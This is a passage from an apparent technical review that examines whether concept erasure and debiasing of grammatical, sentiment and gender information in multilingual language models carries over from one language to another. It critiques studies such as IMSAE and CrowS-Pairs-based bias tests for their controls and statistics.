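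Concept scrubbing would be harder to extend to a second language than one-layer erasure. If erasers fitted on English left some of the French signal in the first layer, later layers could build on it, and with each layer the French vectors would differ more from the English ones used to fit the erasers.

Deleting a much smaller subspace can have a precise effect. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, looked for the smallest subspace from which a small neural network can predict part of speech. With 45 tags, the network came within five points of its best accuracy using 4 to 10 dimensions of English BERT, depending on the layer. It needed 26 to 256 dimensions for a control task with arbitrary labels.

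They then found a four-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun, such as singular and plural, and a three-dimensional one for forms of verb. They deleted each from the last layer and asked the model to fill in a missing subject or verb in sentences such as "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Deleting the noun subspace weakened the model's preference for "author" over "authors" but hardly affected its choice between "is" and "are". Deleting the verb subspace did the opposite. The deletions had little effect on which part of speech the model predicted. The probability it gave to nouns in the subject position fell from 0.85 to 0.82 at worst, and the probability it gave to verbs in the verb position from 0.54 to 0.50.

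These subspaces are the smallest ones from which a probe can read the distinction, and Hernandez and Andreas did not train a new probe to test whether it could also be read from outside them. Linear erasure of 45 tags can require deleting up to 44 directions. Two languages could therefore share the ten directions that matter most for reading part of speech but differ in many of the others. A tagger trained on one language would then work well on the other, while an eraser fitted to the first would leave much of the part-of-speech information in the second.

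### Part-of-speech axes across languages

The best evidence that part of speech has a shared encoding across languages comes from Chang and colleagues' study of XLM-R. They collected 8,000 token vectors for each part of speech, sampled evenly from the languages with labelled text, and used linear discriminant analysis to find the axes that best separate the categories. On the axes that separate nouns, verbs and adjectives, the vectors clustered by category rather than language. The axes stayed nearly the same from layer one to layer ten, so axes computed for one layer gave similar plots in the others.

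However, the method favours axes that languages share. Linear discriminant analysis finds axes where the categories are far apart compared with the spread within each category. When the vectors come from many languages, differences between languages add to that spread, so an axis that differs between languages scores badly. The plots show that shared axes exist, which wasn't guaranteed, but they can't show how much part-of-speech information lies elsewhere. For example, a direction that separates nouns from verbs only in Finnish would hardly affect axes fitted on several dozen languages.

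The labels are also rough. Chang and colleagues gave each token every tag it carries anywhere in the treebanks, so a word like "run" counted as both a noun and a verb whatever its role in the sentence. The axes may therefore partly separate words by the tags they can take rather than by how they are used in a given sentence. The researchers also warn that 52 of their 88 languages are Indo-European, which may make languages look more alike than they are.

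None of these studies erases part of speech in one language and trains a new probe in another. The data for this test exist, because treebanks with a common set of tags cover 61 of the languages in the XLM-R study. One could fit LEACE on English, delete the 17 or fewer directions it finds from the vectors of every other language, and train a new tagger in each. The result is hard to predict. A tagger trained on English transfers poorly to Japanese, which could mean that the two languages encode part of speech in different subspaces, or that they use the same subspace but place the categories differently within it.

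### Grammatical features shared by many languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) covers far more languages. The researchers studied grammatical number, gender, tense and other properties in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was built for those 23 languages. Their main tool was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each of a model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

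h ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is a fixed direction representing one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in this vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The experiment had four steps.

1. Train a separate linear probe for each concept in each language, on vectors from the middle layer.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects each probe's prediction, and keep the 32 most influential features per probe.
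3. Call a feature multilingual if it is in the top 32 for at least two languages.
4. Switch off the multilingual features and run the probes again.

For some concepts, the lists of the 32 most influential features overlapped by as much as 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Switching off all the multilingual features lowered the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%. A few features that many languages share therefore account for most of what the probes use.

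The overlap is good evidence of shared directions because the French and Hindi probes were trained separately, so nothing forced them to rely on the same features. In that respect it is stronger evidence than the part-of-speech axes from XLM-R, which came from pooled data.

The fall to 61% is weaker evidence that the shared features hold all the information. The researchers chose those features because the probes depended on them, so removing them was bound to lower the probes' accuracy, and the paper describes no retraining afterwards. A new French probe might have recovered tense or number from other directions, as new gender probes did in the biography experiment. The threshold of two languages is also low, since a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese counts as multilingual.

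Switching off a feature also differs from projecting out its direction. The dictionary has eight times as many features as the vector has coordinates, so their directions can't all be perpendicular, and after one feature is switched off, others still contribute along its direction. The dictionary may also bias the result toward features shared across languages, because it was trained mostly on English text and a feature used only in Chinese had less chance of getting its own entry. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced Llama's vectors, the model kept 93% of its predictive performance in English and 81% in Chinese.

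Pairs of grammatical values also shared multilingual features, 13.9% on average and 40.6% for masculine gender and singular number. The researchers point out that many languages mark gender and number on the same word. An eraser for masculine gender would then also remove some information about number, and how much would depend on the language.

In a separate test, the researchers fixed one feature at a high value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the translation's tense, number or gender without changing its other properties. In other cases, fixing one feature wasn't enough to change the property, or the output became nonsense.

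### Swapping a grammatical value instead of erasing it

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, avoided dictionaries and worked with single directions. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet", which call for "is" and "are". Let b be the model's vector for the singular sentence at some position and s its vector for the plural one. For a direction a of length 1, they replaced b with

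b + (s · a − b · a) a.

The swap gives the singular sentence the plural sentence's value along a direction a and leaves everything perpendicular to a unchanged. The direction was trained until the swap made the model prefer "are", then applied to sentence pairs in other languages.

The tests covered three constructions in up to fifteen languages: number agreement between subject and verb, agreement of "he" and "she" with a person's name, and questions such as "I know what she saw", in which the object has moved to the front. The "he" and "she" test concerns a person's gender, not grammatical gender. In all four models, which had between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, a direction learned in one language also worked in others. It worked significantly better than in the controls, which paired the sentences with unrelated continuations or applied the direction to a different construction.

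Transfer was weaker between languages whose syntax differed more, at all nine sentence positions analysed. Language family predicted transfer less well. For the questions, swaps within a family worked no better than swaps across all languages, possibly because the test languages for that construction were already fairly similar.

Partial sharing predicts graded transfer. If languages shared one identical direction for number, distance should make no difference, and if each language had its own, nothing should transfer. But a swap requires less than an erasure. It needs only one direction that the model's later layers respond to, and it can work perfectly while a second direction still carries the singular value. Boguraev and colleagues' account of earlier cross-lingual work covers probes, causal methods and sparse features, but it describes no experiment that erases a grammatical concept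 in one language and trains a new probe in another.

### Grammatical gender across languages

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, often arbitrarily when the nouns name things. The sun is masculine in French and feminine in German. Grammatical gender is therefore a different concept from the gender of the people in biographies, although the two coincide for words like "woman".

Schröter and Basirat measured how well multilingual BERT's vectors predict the grammatical gender of nouns in Arabic, Beja, Danish, German, Greek, Italian and Russian. Beja, a language of north-east Africa, was not in the model's training data. The study used about 5,000 nouns per language (555 for Beja) and trained a logistic regression classifier on one language's nouns at each layer. The score is how much the classifier's prediction reduces uncertainty about a noun's gender beyond knowing how common each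 gender is, so zero means the vectors don't help.

Matching gender systems mattered more than language family when gender classifiers were applied to other languages. Arabic and Italian, which both distinguish masculine from feminine, were the best languages to train on. Danish was among the worst, as its genders are common and neuter. Classifiers trained on German or Russian predicted gender about as well in Italian as in their training language. Greek classifiers scored about 0.3 on German and Italian and close to zero on Russian.

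Low scores here are hard to interpret because the researchers did not recentre the classifiers for each target language and set negative scores to zero. A classifier with the right direction but the wrong threshold would therefore score the same as one with no useful direction. The classifiers may have had the right direction but the wrong threshold for Greek and Russian, which both have masculine, feminine and neuter genders.

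The high scores could come from nouns for people. The nouns are taken from treebanks of running text, and the paper describes no step that removes those for people. A classifier could learn from the Italian words for "mother" and "brother" and do well on the Arabic ones because the model represents the gender of people similarly in both languages. Testing only inanimate nouns would show whether anything else transfers. The genders of these nouns probably agree little across languages, as with the word for "sun", but the model might still have a common way of marking that a noun belongs to the same class as the articles and adjectives around it.

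The scores rose through the layers, peaked in layers 9 to 11 and fell slightly in the last one, both within and between languages. An erasure test of grammatical gender should therefore cover layers 9 to 11 as well as the last.

Xiao and Li used only inanimate nouns to estimate a grammatical gender direction and then projected it out, but they did this separately for Spanish and French. The overlap between grammatical gender and the gender of persons did not differ consistently between their multilingual and single-language models. In Spanish, 92% of the gap between words like *actor* and *actriz* remained after the projection in a Spanish-only model, compared with 78% in multilingual BERT and 83% in XLM-R. In French, 78% remained in a French-only model, 77% in multilingual BERT and 76% in XLM-R.

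Even these figures need care, because the paper defines the gap in two ways, neither of which involves a new probe. One definition measures the gap along the direction that the projection deleted, so it would always be zero. The published numbers make sense only under the other definition, which uses a separate direction for the gender of persons.

The cross-lingual test is missing, but it would take little work because Xiao and Li have published their vectors. Anyone could use them to check whether French gender can still be decoded after deleting the Spanish gender direction.

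### Subtracting a language's average vector

The earlier study closest in spirit to cross-lingual erasure is *Cross-neutralising* (Choenni and Shutova, 2020). Choenni and Shutova asked whether multilingual BERT and XLM-R encode languages' grammatical properties jointly. They took 25 properties from the World Atlas of Language Structures, such as whether a possessor comes before or after the noun. They trained a small neural network to predict each property from sentence vectors in up to seven languages, then tested it on a close relative of each. The training and test pairs included Danish and Swedish, Portuguese and Spanish, and Hindi and Marathi.

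They then averaged 10,000 sentence vectors from one test language, subtracted that average from the vectors of the test languages, and ran the same network again. They reasoned that if each language encodes its properties independently, subtracting the Spanish average should worsen the results only for Spanish. If the encoding is joint, the results should also worsen for languages that share the property with Spanish, but not for the rest.

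That is mostly what happened. These are the changes in accuracy, in points, for the order of possessor and noun in multilingual BERT:

| Average subtracted | Languages with the same order | Languages with a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | −34 | 0 |
| Polish | +9 | −11 |
| Spanish | −50 | +1 |
| Marathi | −84 | 0 |
| Bulgarian | −60 | +6 |
| French | −42 | +1 |

The figures for languages with the same word order seem to include the language whose average was subtracted, because Bulgarian, the only test language with no dominant word order, still has an entry in that column. Part of each fall therefore comes from subtracting a language's own average. The Marathi row does show an effect on another language. Swedish is the only other test language with Marathi's word order, so even if Marathi lost 100 points, Swedish must have lost at least 68.

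Choenni and Shutova conclude that the models encode these properties jointly across languages. The pattern doesn't establish this, because it would also appear if the languages shared no direction. Suppose three languages have average vectors along three perpendicular axes, and the classifier predicts "possessor after noun" when the first coordinate plus the second minus the third is positive.

| Language | Possessor | Average vector | Score | After subtracting the Spanish average | New score |
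|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | After noun | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| French | After noun | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Swedish | Before noun | (0, 0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 0, 1) | −2 |

Subtracting the Spanish average lowers every language's score by the same amount, which harms the languages on the Spanish side of the threshold and can't harm the others. French drops to the threshold, where its sentences land on either side more or less at random, while Swedish moves further into its correct region. Spanish and French have nothing in common in this space except the label that one classifier learned to give them.

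One case in the study supports this explanation. The classifier always predicted the wrong value for how Spanish forms yes-or-no questions. When the researchers subtracted the Spanish average, accuracy fell for the languages that do have that value. They take this to mean that the model encodes the wrong value for Spanish. The drop also follows from the arithmetic, in which only the classifier's score for Spanish matters.

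Subtraction also removes no information here. It shifts every vector by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change, and a new classifier with a different threshold would do exactly as well as before. In the example, adding 1 to the score restores every answer. Projection, by contrast, removes the differences along a direction, and changing the threshold can't restore them.

Choenni and Shutova also subtracted each language's own average. Every language's average is then zero, so the average for every value of a property is zero too, and by the condition in *LEACE* no linear probe can do better than a constant guess. But this removes all 25 properties at once, along with every other average difference between the languages, so it can't show how the model encodes any one of them.

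The hardest problem is that each property is constant within a language. Every French sentence has the label "possessor after noun", so a probe trained only on French has a baseline of 100% and nothing to learn. The usual erasure test, which trains a new probe in the target language to see whether it can recover the concept, therefore doesn't apply. The classifier only has to sort languages into groups, and it may do so by recognising relatives of its training languages. This would explain why Polish is the exception in the table. Its training partner was Czech, which has no dominant order, while Polish puts the possessor after the noun, so a classifier that grouped Polish with Czech would mislabel it.

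### Sentiment and emotion

Research on sentiment has better random controls, but the main experiments use English. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, built a direction for valence (how positive or negative a text is) from about 50 short passages for each of nine categories, such as joy, anger and neutral. The method averages the model's vectors within each category and uses the direction along which the nine averages vary most.

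Radwan then projected this direction out of the model's vectors at every layer and token, and measured how well a classifier could tell positive from negative sentences in SST-2, a standard set of English film reviews.

| Model | Accuracy before | After deleting the valence direction | Average loss from a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 0.88 points |
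| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 0.08 points |

Radwan did not retrain the unmodified model's classifier after the deletion, so the fall to 50.5% shows only that the deletion disrupted what that classifier relied on. A new one might still find sentiment in Qwen3-8B. The control is also weak. Radwan drew only three random directions per model, and a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually carries a tiny share of the variance. Deleting one therefore changes the vectors far less than deleting a direction chosen for its large variation.

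*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) addresses that weakness. They computed directions for eight emotions from labelled English comments in two small Qwen2.5 models. The eight directions sum to zero, so they span at most seven dimensions. For each text, they deleted a random seven-dimensional subspace, measured how much the vectors changed, and then deleted just enough of the emotion subspace to change them by the same amount. They measured the effect on the model's choice between "positive" and "negative" and repeated the comparison with 50 random subspaces.

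The matched comparison gave much smaller effects. On tweets, removing emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing random ones in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 1.10 points more in the 3-billion one. On SST-2, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A probe using only the eight emotion scores classified the tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy, so the directions contain a lot of sentiment information, but the models depend on it rather little.

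The two studies are compatible. Radwan deleted a direction at every layer and used a fixed classifier, while Khan and colleagues changed one layer, limited the size of the change and looked at the model's answers. The large losses in Radwan's experiment are probably partly due to the size of the change and the fixed classifier.

Radwan reports transfer between kinds of data, not between languages. A sentiment classifier trained on text scores also worked on images, sounds and recordings of brain activity. But each kind of data had its own valence axis in its own model, so the result doesn't show a common direction. The scores don't measure transfer either. They are AUC values, the chance that a positive example ranks above a negative one, and a classifier with only a slope and a threshold can only preserve or reverse the ranking. Images therefore score 0.961 whether the classifier was trained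 on text, sound or brain recordings. Similarly, in a multilingual version, a French valence axis that ranks French reviews correctly would not show that English and French share one.

Neither study tests whether erasing sentiment in one language removes it in another, and neither paper's review of earlier work describes such a test. The closest study in Khan and colleagues' review, by Reichman and colleagues, identified a low-dimensional emotion space across several languages. A shared space would make erasure more likely to transfer, but sentiment would also have to be unreadable from any direction outside that space in the target language.

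Using the same directions and models, Khan and colleagues found a clear effect on tweets and almost none on film reviews. If an eraser fitted on English tweets fails on French film reviews, the change from tweets to reviews could therefore be responsible. A direct test should begin by trying the same eraser on English film reviews, to show how much of the failure comes from that change.

### Negation

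Among the concepts in this group, an operation learned in English has worked most clearly in other languages for negation. In the 2026 negation study, a direction estimated from English removed negation from three models' output in other languages in 88% to 99% of cases. This fits the results on grammatical agreement, where a single direction learned in one language could also change what a model wrote in another.

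As with those swaps, changing the output is easier than erasing the concept, so the test still needs a probe trained in the target language after the deletion. The sentences for the probe are easy to make, since each needs only a version with the negation and one without.

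## Fairness gaps after erasure with one or several other languages

A probe's accuracy doesn't directly measure whether a classifier, such as one that screens job applicants, treats women and men alike. Shao and colleagues judged cross-lingual erasure by its effect on a classifier's decisions. Their method, Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure (IMSAE), uses several languages at once to learn what to delete, and they tested it on eight models.

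### The true-positive-rate gap

A classifier's true positive rate for a profession is the share of people in that profession whom it labels correctly. The true-positive-rate gap compares this rate between two groups. For a profession c, it is

gap(c) = | P(predicted c | woman, true c) − P(predicted c | man, true c) |.

If a classifier recognises 80 of 100 male surgeons and 60 of 100 female ones, the gap for surgeons is 20 points. Shao and colleagues combine the gaps for all professions into one number, where lower is fairer, but do not give the formula. Researchers often use the root mean square, which gives the widest gaps the most weight. With that formula, chance differences in small professions add to the total, so a language with few test biographies will tend to show a wider gap even if the classifier treats both groups the same.

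The fairness gap can shrink even if the concept can still be predicted from the representations. For example, a classifier that labels everyone a teacher has a gap of zero, because it labels all teachers correctly and everyone else incorrectly whatever their gender, but a probe could still predict gender perfectly. A gap can also remain after a successful erasure, because gender may still be predictable within a single profession. If the representations of female surgeons are less typical of surgeons than those of male surgeons, the classifier will still misclassify a larger share of the women.

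Shao and colleagues did not report a new gender probe, so their evidence that erasure removed gender is a set of t-SNE plots, which place similar vectors close together in two dimensions. In the plot for multilingual BERT, French biographies of women and men form separate clusters before erasure and mix after it, even when the eraser was fitted without French data. But t-SNE mostly preserves which points are close neighbours, so the plots can hide a direction that a linear probe would easily detect. In the same model, erasure without French data reduced the French fairness gap only from 22.8 to 22.2 points.

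### One source language

Shao and colleagues first fitted SAL, INLP and SentenceDebias on English biographies alone. The German gaps, in points, were:

| Model | Before | SAL | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 27.6 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 26.8 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 23.2 |

Erasure with English data reduced the German fairness gap in multilingual BERT with all three methods but had no effect in the two larger models. Results were similar in the other five models, also versions of LLaMA and Mistral, where SAL with English data changed the German gap by between −0.8 and +0.2 points.

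The improvement in multilingual BERT is therefore an exception, and a strange one, because SAL fitted on German itself barely helped in that model. Knowing the size of the German sample would help in judging this result, but the table of sample sizes lists Spanish instead of German.

Some of these changes are probably noise. In Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, SentenceDebias fitted on German widened the German gap from 26.6 to 32.4 points. There is no obvious reason why an eraser would make a classifier that much less fair in the language the eraser was fitted on.

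### How IMSAE works

IMSAE runs SAL repeatedly on different groups of source languages and combines the projections. It takes representations x with labels z and a list of language groups, which may overlap.

1. Start with a projection P that changes nothing (the identity matrix).
2. Take the next group of languages. For each text, multiply its representation by its label, and add up the results to get a cross-covariance matrix Ω.
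3. Replace Ω with PΩ, so that directions already deleted no longer count.
4. Take the singular value decomposition of Ω, as in SAL, and keep the k directions that go least with the label as the columns of a matrix U.
5. Replace P with UUᵀP and go back to step 2 until no groups remain.

The final P can be applied, without labels, to text in any language. If there is only one group, the method is SAL when that group contains one language and the pooled eraser when it contains every language. Shao and colleagues call the pooled eraser FullyJoint and use it as a baseline.

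The most thorough version uses every possible group of languages, so three languages give seven groups. Most of these appear redundant algebraically. Step 2 is a plain sum over texts, so the matrix for English and German together is the English matrix plus the German one. If each step deletes every direction in its matrix, the larger groups add nothing once the method has processed each language alone, and the order of the steps doesn't matter.

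Shao and colleagues compared two orders of erasure, pooled first and single languages first, and found similar results. They suggest that the main bias directions are stable, but deleting all the bias directions at each step would produce the same finding. If each step deletes only some of them, the choice of groups and their order can affect the result. They do not report how many directions they deleted.

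### The assumption about unseen languages

Suppose the English gender vector is (1, 0, 0) and the German one is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Fitting IMSAE on both languages deletes the first two coordinates. This completely removes a French gender vector of (0.8, 0.6, 0), whereas the English eraser alone would leave 0.6 of its length and the German eraser alone would leave 0.28. If the French vector is (0.8, 0, 0.6) instead, 0.6 of its length remains however we combine English and German.

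The method therefore needs some reason to expect the unseen language to resemble a mixture of the source languages. Shao and colleagues assume that a small number C of core vectors X̄₁ to X̄_C underlies all languages. For each value h of a hidden variable, the average representation in language ℓ is a weighted sum of the core averages:

E[X_ℓ | h] = ζ_ℓ,h,1 E[X̄₁ | h] + … + ζ_ℓ,h,C E[X̄_C | h].

They also assume that the representation is independent of the label given h, and they expect C to be smaller than the number of languages. Every language's cross-covariance matrix then combines the same parts in different proportions. Each group of source languages gives another set of proportions, and they hope that one set will be close to the missing language's.

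This is encouraging but not a guarantee. The weights ζ can differ for every value of h, so there can be up to C times as many separate parts as there are values of h. With two core vectors and ten values of h, there could be twenty parts, far more than two or three source languages can cover.

### Biographies

The table below averages the published changes in the gap over all eight models. Negative numbers mean a fairer classifier.

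| | English | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap before erasure | 13.6 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| SAL fitted on one other language | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| IMSAE fitted on both other languages | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| SAL fitted on the target language | −1.0 | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| One pooled eraser for all three languages | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| IMSAE fitted on all three languages | −1.0 | −1.3 | −2.6 |

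When the erasure is fitted without data from the target language, adding a second source language narrows the fairness gap slightly in French and hardly at all in the other languages. The French gap still averages more than 21 points. French data alone narrows it more than twice as much as English and German data together, which is consistent with the language-specific gender directions in the 2022 experiment.

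IMSAE clearly beats the pooled eraser, as the theory predicts. But adding other languages to the target's own data does not help on average. The average improvement is 1.6 points, against 1.7 for SAL on the target language alone. The changes in Shao and colleagues' table show the extra languages reducing bias further only in multilingual BERT, although the paper reports this for two of its three featured models. In Mistral-7B-Instruct the three gaps fell by 6.0 points in total with IMSAE and by 6.2 with SAL, and in LLaMA-3.1-8B they fell by 8.8 and 11.6.

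Erasure rarely lowers profession accuracy by more than one point. The exception is accuracy in English, which falls by one to four points in the larger models when the erasure is fitted on English.

### Hate speech

The second collection consists of tweets in English, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese, which a classifier sorts into hate speech and other tweets. The protected attributes describe the person who wrote the tweet: gender, age (young or old), race (white or not) and country (the United States or elsewhere). These labels come from user profiles. The following table shows the gaps in multilingual BERT before and after IMSAE fitted on the other four languages:

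| Attribute | English | Spanish | Italian | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4.1 → 6.0 | 10.2 → 1.0 | left out | 6.2 → 1.5 | 1.0 → 6.0 |
| Gender | 4.4 → 0.1 | 3.6 → 5.9 | 2.1 → 3.1 | 11.6 → 12.0 | 12.0 → 6.8 |
| Age | 9.1 → 0.1 | 12.9 → 4.9 | 3.6 → 0.8 | 8.8 → 3.8 | 17.6 → 21.0 |
| Country | 6.7 → 1.3 | 5.1 → 4.7 | 1.7 → 3.3 | left out | 5.1 → 0.2 |

Erasure narrowed eleven fairness gaps and widened seven, while accuracy changed by at most two points. Shao and colleagues summarise these results by the largest reduction for each attribute, such as 9.2 points for race and 5.2 for gender. This summary omits the widened gaps, which make up more than a third of the cases.

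The 5.2-point gender result comes from 163 Portuguese test tweets, 60 in one gender group and 103 in the other. Computing the gap means splitting each group again by whether the tweet is hate speech. If half of the smaller group's tweets are hate speech, each of its rates depends on about 30 tweets, and a single changed prediction moves a rate by about three points.

One of the two groups in the Italian race data has only five test tweets, so Shao and colleagues left that result out of the main table. In the appendix, the Italian race gap widens from 32.6 to 55.8 points after erasure without Italian data and falls to 7.4 with it, but five tweets are too few for either number to mean much. Shao and colleagues also left Polish out of the country comparison because one group has only three test tweets.

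The appendix gives results for all eight models, so we can check whether the gaps change in a consistent direction. For age, race and country, again excluding the two tiny groups, there are 104 comparisons without target-language data. The gap narrowed in 60, widened in 43 and stayed the same in one. English, which has by far the largest test sets, did best, with 18 of 24 gaps narrowing. In the other four languages, 42 gaps narrowed and 37 widened, about what we would expect if erasure moved the gap up or down at random.

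The English improvements look real, but erasure transfer explains them poorly. SAL fitted on English tweets widened the English age gap in all eight models, by 0.4 to 1.3 points, while IMSAE fitted on Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese cut it from 9.1 to 0.1 in multilingual BERT. If IMSAE had narrowed the gap by removing English age information, SAL fitted on English should have narrowed it too.

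IMSAE deletes more directions than single-language SAL does, and the extra deletions may change the classifier's decisions for reasons unrelated to age. Deleting the same number of random directions would test this, but Shao and colleagues did not run that control.

### Stack Exchange posts

Shao and colleagues built the third collection themselves from English, Russian and Portuguese posts on a family of question-and-answer websites. They wanted to test beyond Western European languages, using text that Russian speakers wrote because translated datasets miss biases specific to a culture. The protected attribute is the writer's reputation score on the site, with the top 1% of users in one group and the bottom 98% in the other. The classifier predicts whether a post was helpful (four or more upvotes) or not (none).

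The test sets are much larger than those for tweets, with 14,205 posts in English, 8,300 in Russian and 5,847 in Portuguese. But upvotes are a major source of reputation, so the attribute to be removed and the property to be predicted are closely related. These are the results for multilingual BERT, with the classifier's accuracy followed by the gap in points:

| Target | No erasure | SAL on one other language (average) | IMSAE on both other languages | SAL on the target language |
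|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.5%, 10.7 | 67.3%, 11.0 | 63.3%, 1.4 | 63.2%, 1.3 |
| Portuguese | 78.3%, 16.2 | 78.3%, 16.2 | 58.6%, 1.7 | 58.7%, 1.4 |
| Russian | 70.0%, 18.0 | 69.7%, 18.1 | 69.4%, 17.9 | 58.1%, 2.9 |

Transfer failed most clearly in the study with single-language SAL. Across the eight models, an eraser fitted on the target language narrowed the gap by 4.6 to 16.6 points, while an eraser fitted on one other language changed it by at most 0.8 points in any of the 48 comparisons. The pooled eraser also failed in multilingual BERT, leaving gaps of 10.7, 15.4 and 17.7, even though its data included the target language. We would expect these results if the reputation directions of the three languages are close to perpendicular.

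With two source languages, IMSAE nearly closes the English and Portuguese gaps but leaves the Russian one at 17.9. Shao and colleagues suggest that Russian is harder because of its script, case system and word order. But with one source language, reputation erasure also fails between English and Portuguese, so Russian does not stand out.

### Did the Portuguese gap close because the classifier got worse?

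In multilingual BERT, the Portuguese gap fell from 16.2 to 1.7 points while accuracy fell from 78.3% to 58.6%. A classifier that guesses at random has no gap, so some of the improvement must come from worse predictions. To estimate how much, suppose the classifier kept its old predictions for some posts and flipped a coin for the rest. Coin flips shrink the gap and the accuracy above 50% by the same proportion. Accuracy above 50% fell from 28.3 points to 8.6, so the gap would fall to 8.6 / 28.3 × 16.2 = 4.9 points.

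| Target and model | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after | Gap expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, multilingual BERT | 78.3% → 58.6% | 16.2 → 1.7 | 4.9 |
| Portuguese, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 82.6% → 64.5% | 22.4 → 9.3 | 10.0 |
| Portuguese, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 81.4% → 63.3% | 20.9 → 11.2 | 8.9 |
| English, multilingual BERT | 67.5% → 63.3% | 10.7 → 1.4 | 8.1 |
| English, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 68.4% → 64.1% | 11.2 → 5.1 | 8.6 |
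| English, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 66.8% → 63.2% | 9.5 → 3.2 | 7.5 |

The estimate assumes equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful posts, but Shao and colleagues do not report these numbers. On that assumption, worse predictions explain most or all of the Portuguese improvement. In Mistral, the gap is wider than coin flips would have left it. The English gap, however, fell much further than the loss of accuracy can explain.

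Shao and colleagues claim in the abstract that IMSAE beats single-language and cross-lingual methods "while maintaining model utility". This is fair for the biographies and tweets, apart from small losses in English, but not for these posts. They acknowledge in the body of the paper that erasure badly damages the classifier for Portuguese and Russian when the target language's own data are included. The Portuguese loss is just as large in the version that is supposed to contain no Portuguese.

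### An unexplained match

For multilingual BERT, IMSAE without Portuguese data and SAL fitted on Portuguese data give almost the same accuracy (58.6% and 58.7%) and almost the same fairness gap (1.7 and 1.4). The two methods also match for English. These matches hold in all eight models, where accuracy differs by at most 0.3 points and the gap by at most 0.8. But for Russian, IMSAE without Russian data gives nearly the same results as no erasure in every model.

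This combination is hard to explain as transfer if each language has one reputation direction. Deleting the Portuguese and Russian directions together can remove reputation from English only if the English direction lies in the plane they span. Deleting either one alone has no effect on English, so the English direction must be a mixture of both. The Russian direction is then a mixture of the English and Portuguese ones, so deleting those two should remove reputation from Russian, but the Russian gap stayed at 17.9.

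The simplest explanation is that target-language data entered the English and Portuguese fits by mistake. Shao and colleagues don't report such a mistake, and the geometric constraint is looser if their eraser deletes several directions per language, so this remains an inference. Anyone with the code could check it by listing the languages used to fit each eraser. Until someone does, the Russian row is the safest guide to what IMSAE achieves on these posts without target-language data.

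## Stereotype scores after debiasing in another language

The true-positive-rate gap is measured on a classifier trained on top of a language model. Stereotype tests instead compare the probabilities that the model itself assigns to two sentences. On these tests, debiasing in one language often appears to work in others too, which is surprising given the results for gender probes.

### How CrowS-Pairs measures bias

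*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) contains 1,508 pairs of English sentences collected from crowdworkers in the United States. The sentences in each pair differ only in the words that identify a group. For example, one sentence describes an important discovery that "you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist", and the other has "male" instead of "female". The pairs cover nine kinds of bias, including gender, race and religion.

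To score a sentence, the researchers hide the words that both versions share, one at a time, and add up the log probabilities that the model gives them:

score(S) = log P(u₁ | rest of S) + log P(u₂ | rest of S) + …

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the shared words. The words that differ stay visible and don't count toward the score. If they did count, a sentence about John could score higher than one about Shaniqua only because "John" is more common in the model's training text.

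Nangia and colleagues report the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotypical sentence the higher score, which was 60.5% for English BERT. An unbiased model would get 50%. The multilingual studies report the distance from 50% as a bias score, so shares of 40% and 60% both give a score of 10. Lower is better.

Unlike a probe, CrowS-Pairs tests whether the model's own predictions favour stereotypes. A model can encode that a sentence is about a woman without assigning a lower probability to her having made a discovery.

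A low score could also come from a model that has lost the ability to tell the sentences apart and chooses at random. Even that model would usually not score exactly 0 on a small test. With 40 pairs, random choices land 6.3 points from 50% on average.

### Earlier results

In *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations* (2020), Sheng Liang, Dufter and Schütze used English words to find a gender direction in multilingual BERT and deleted it at every layer. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to "he" and "she" as the missing word in sentences like "___ is a professor". Over 302 Chinese occupations, the likelier pronoun was on average 4.0 times as probable as the other before the deletion and 3.4 times after. In English, the average ratio fell from 5.3 to 3.8.

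The effect carried over to Chinese but was small. The deletion also lowered the combined probability of the two Chinese pronouns from 0.31 to 0.17, so it damaged the model's ability to predict either pronoun.

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, ran a broader test on the same model with English, French, German and Dutch versions of CrowS-Pairs. They used three samples of 40 pairs for each of three kinds of bias. They used Wikipedia text in one language to find the directions to delete, then deleted them from the last layer.

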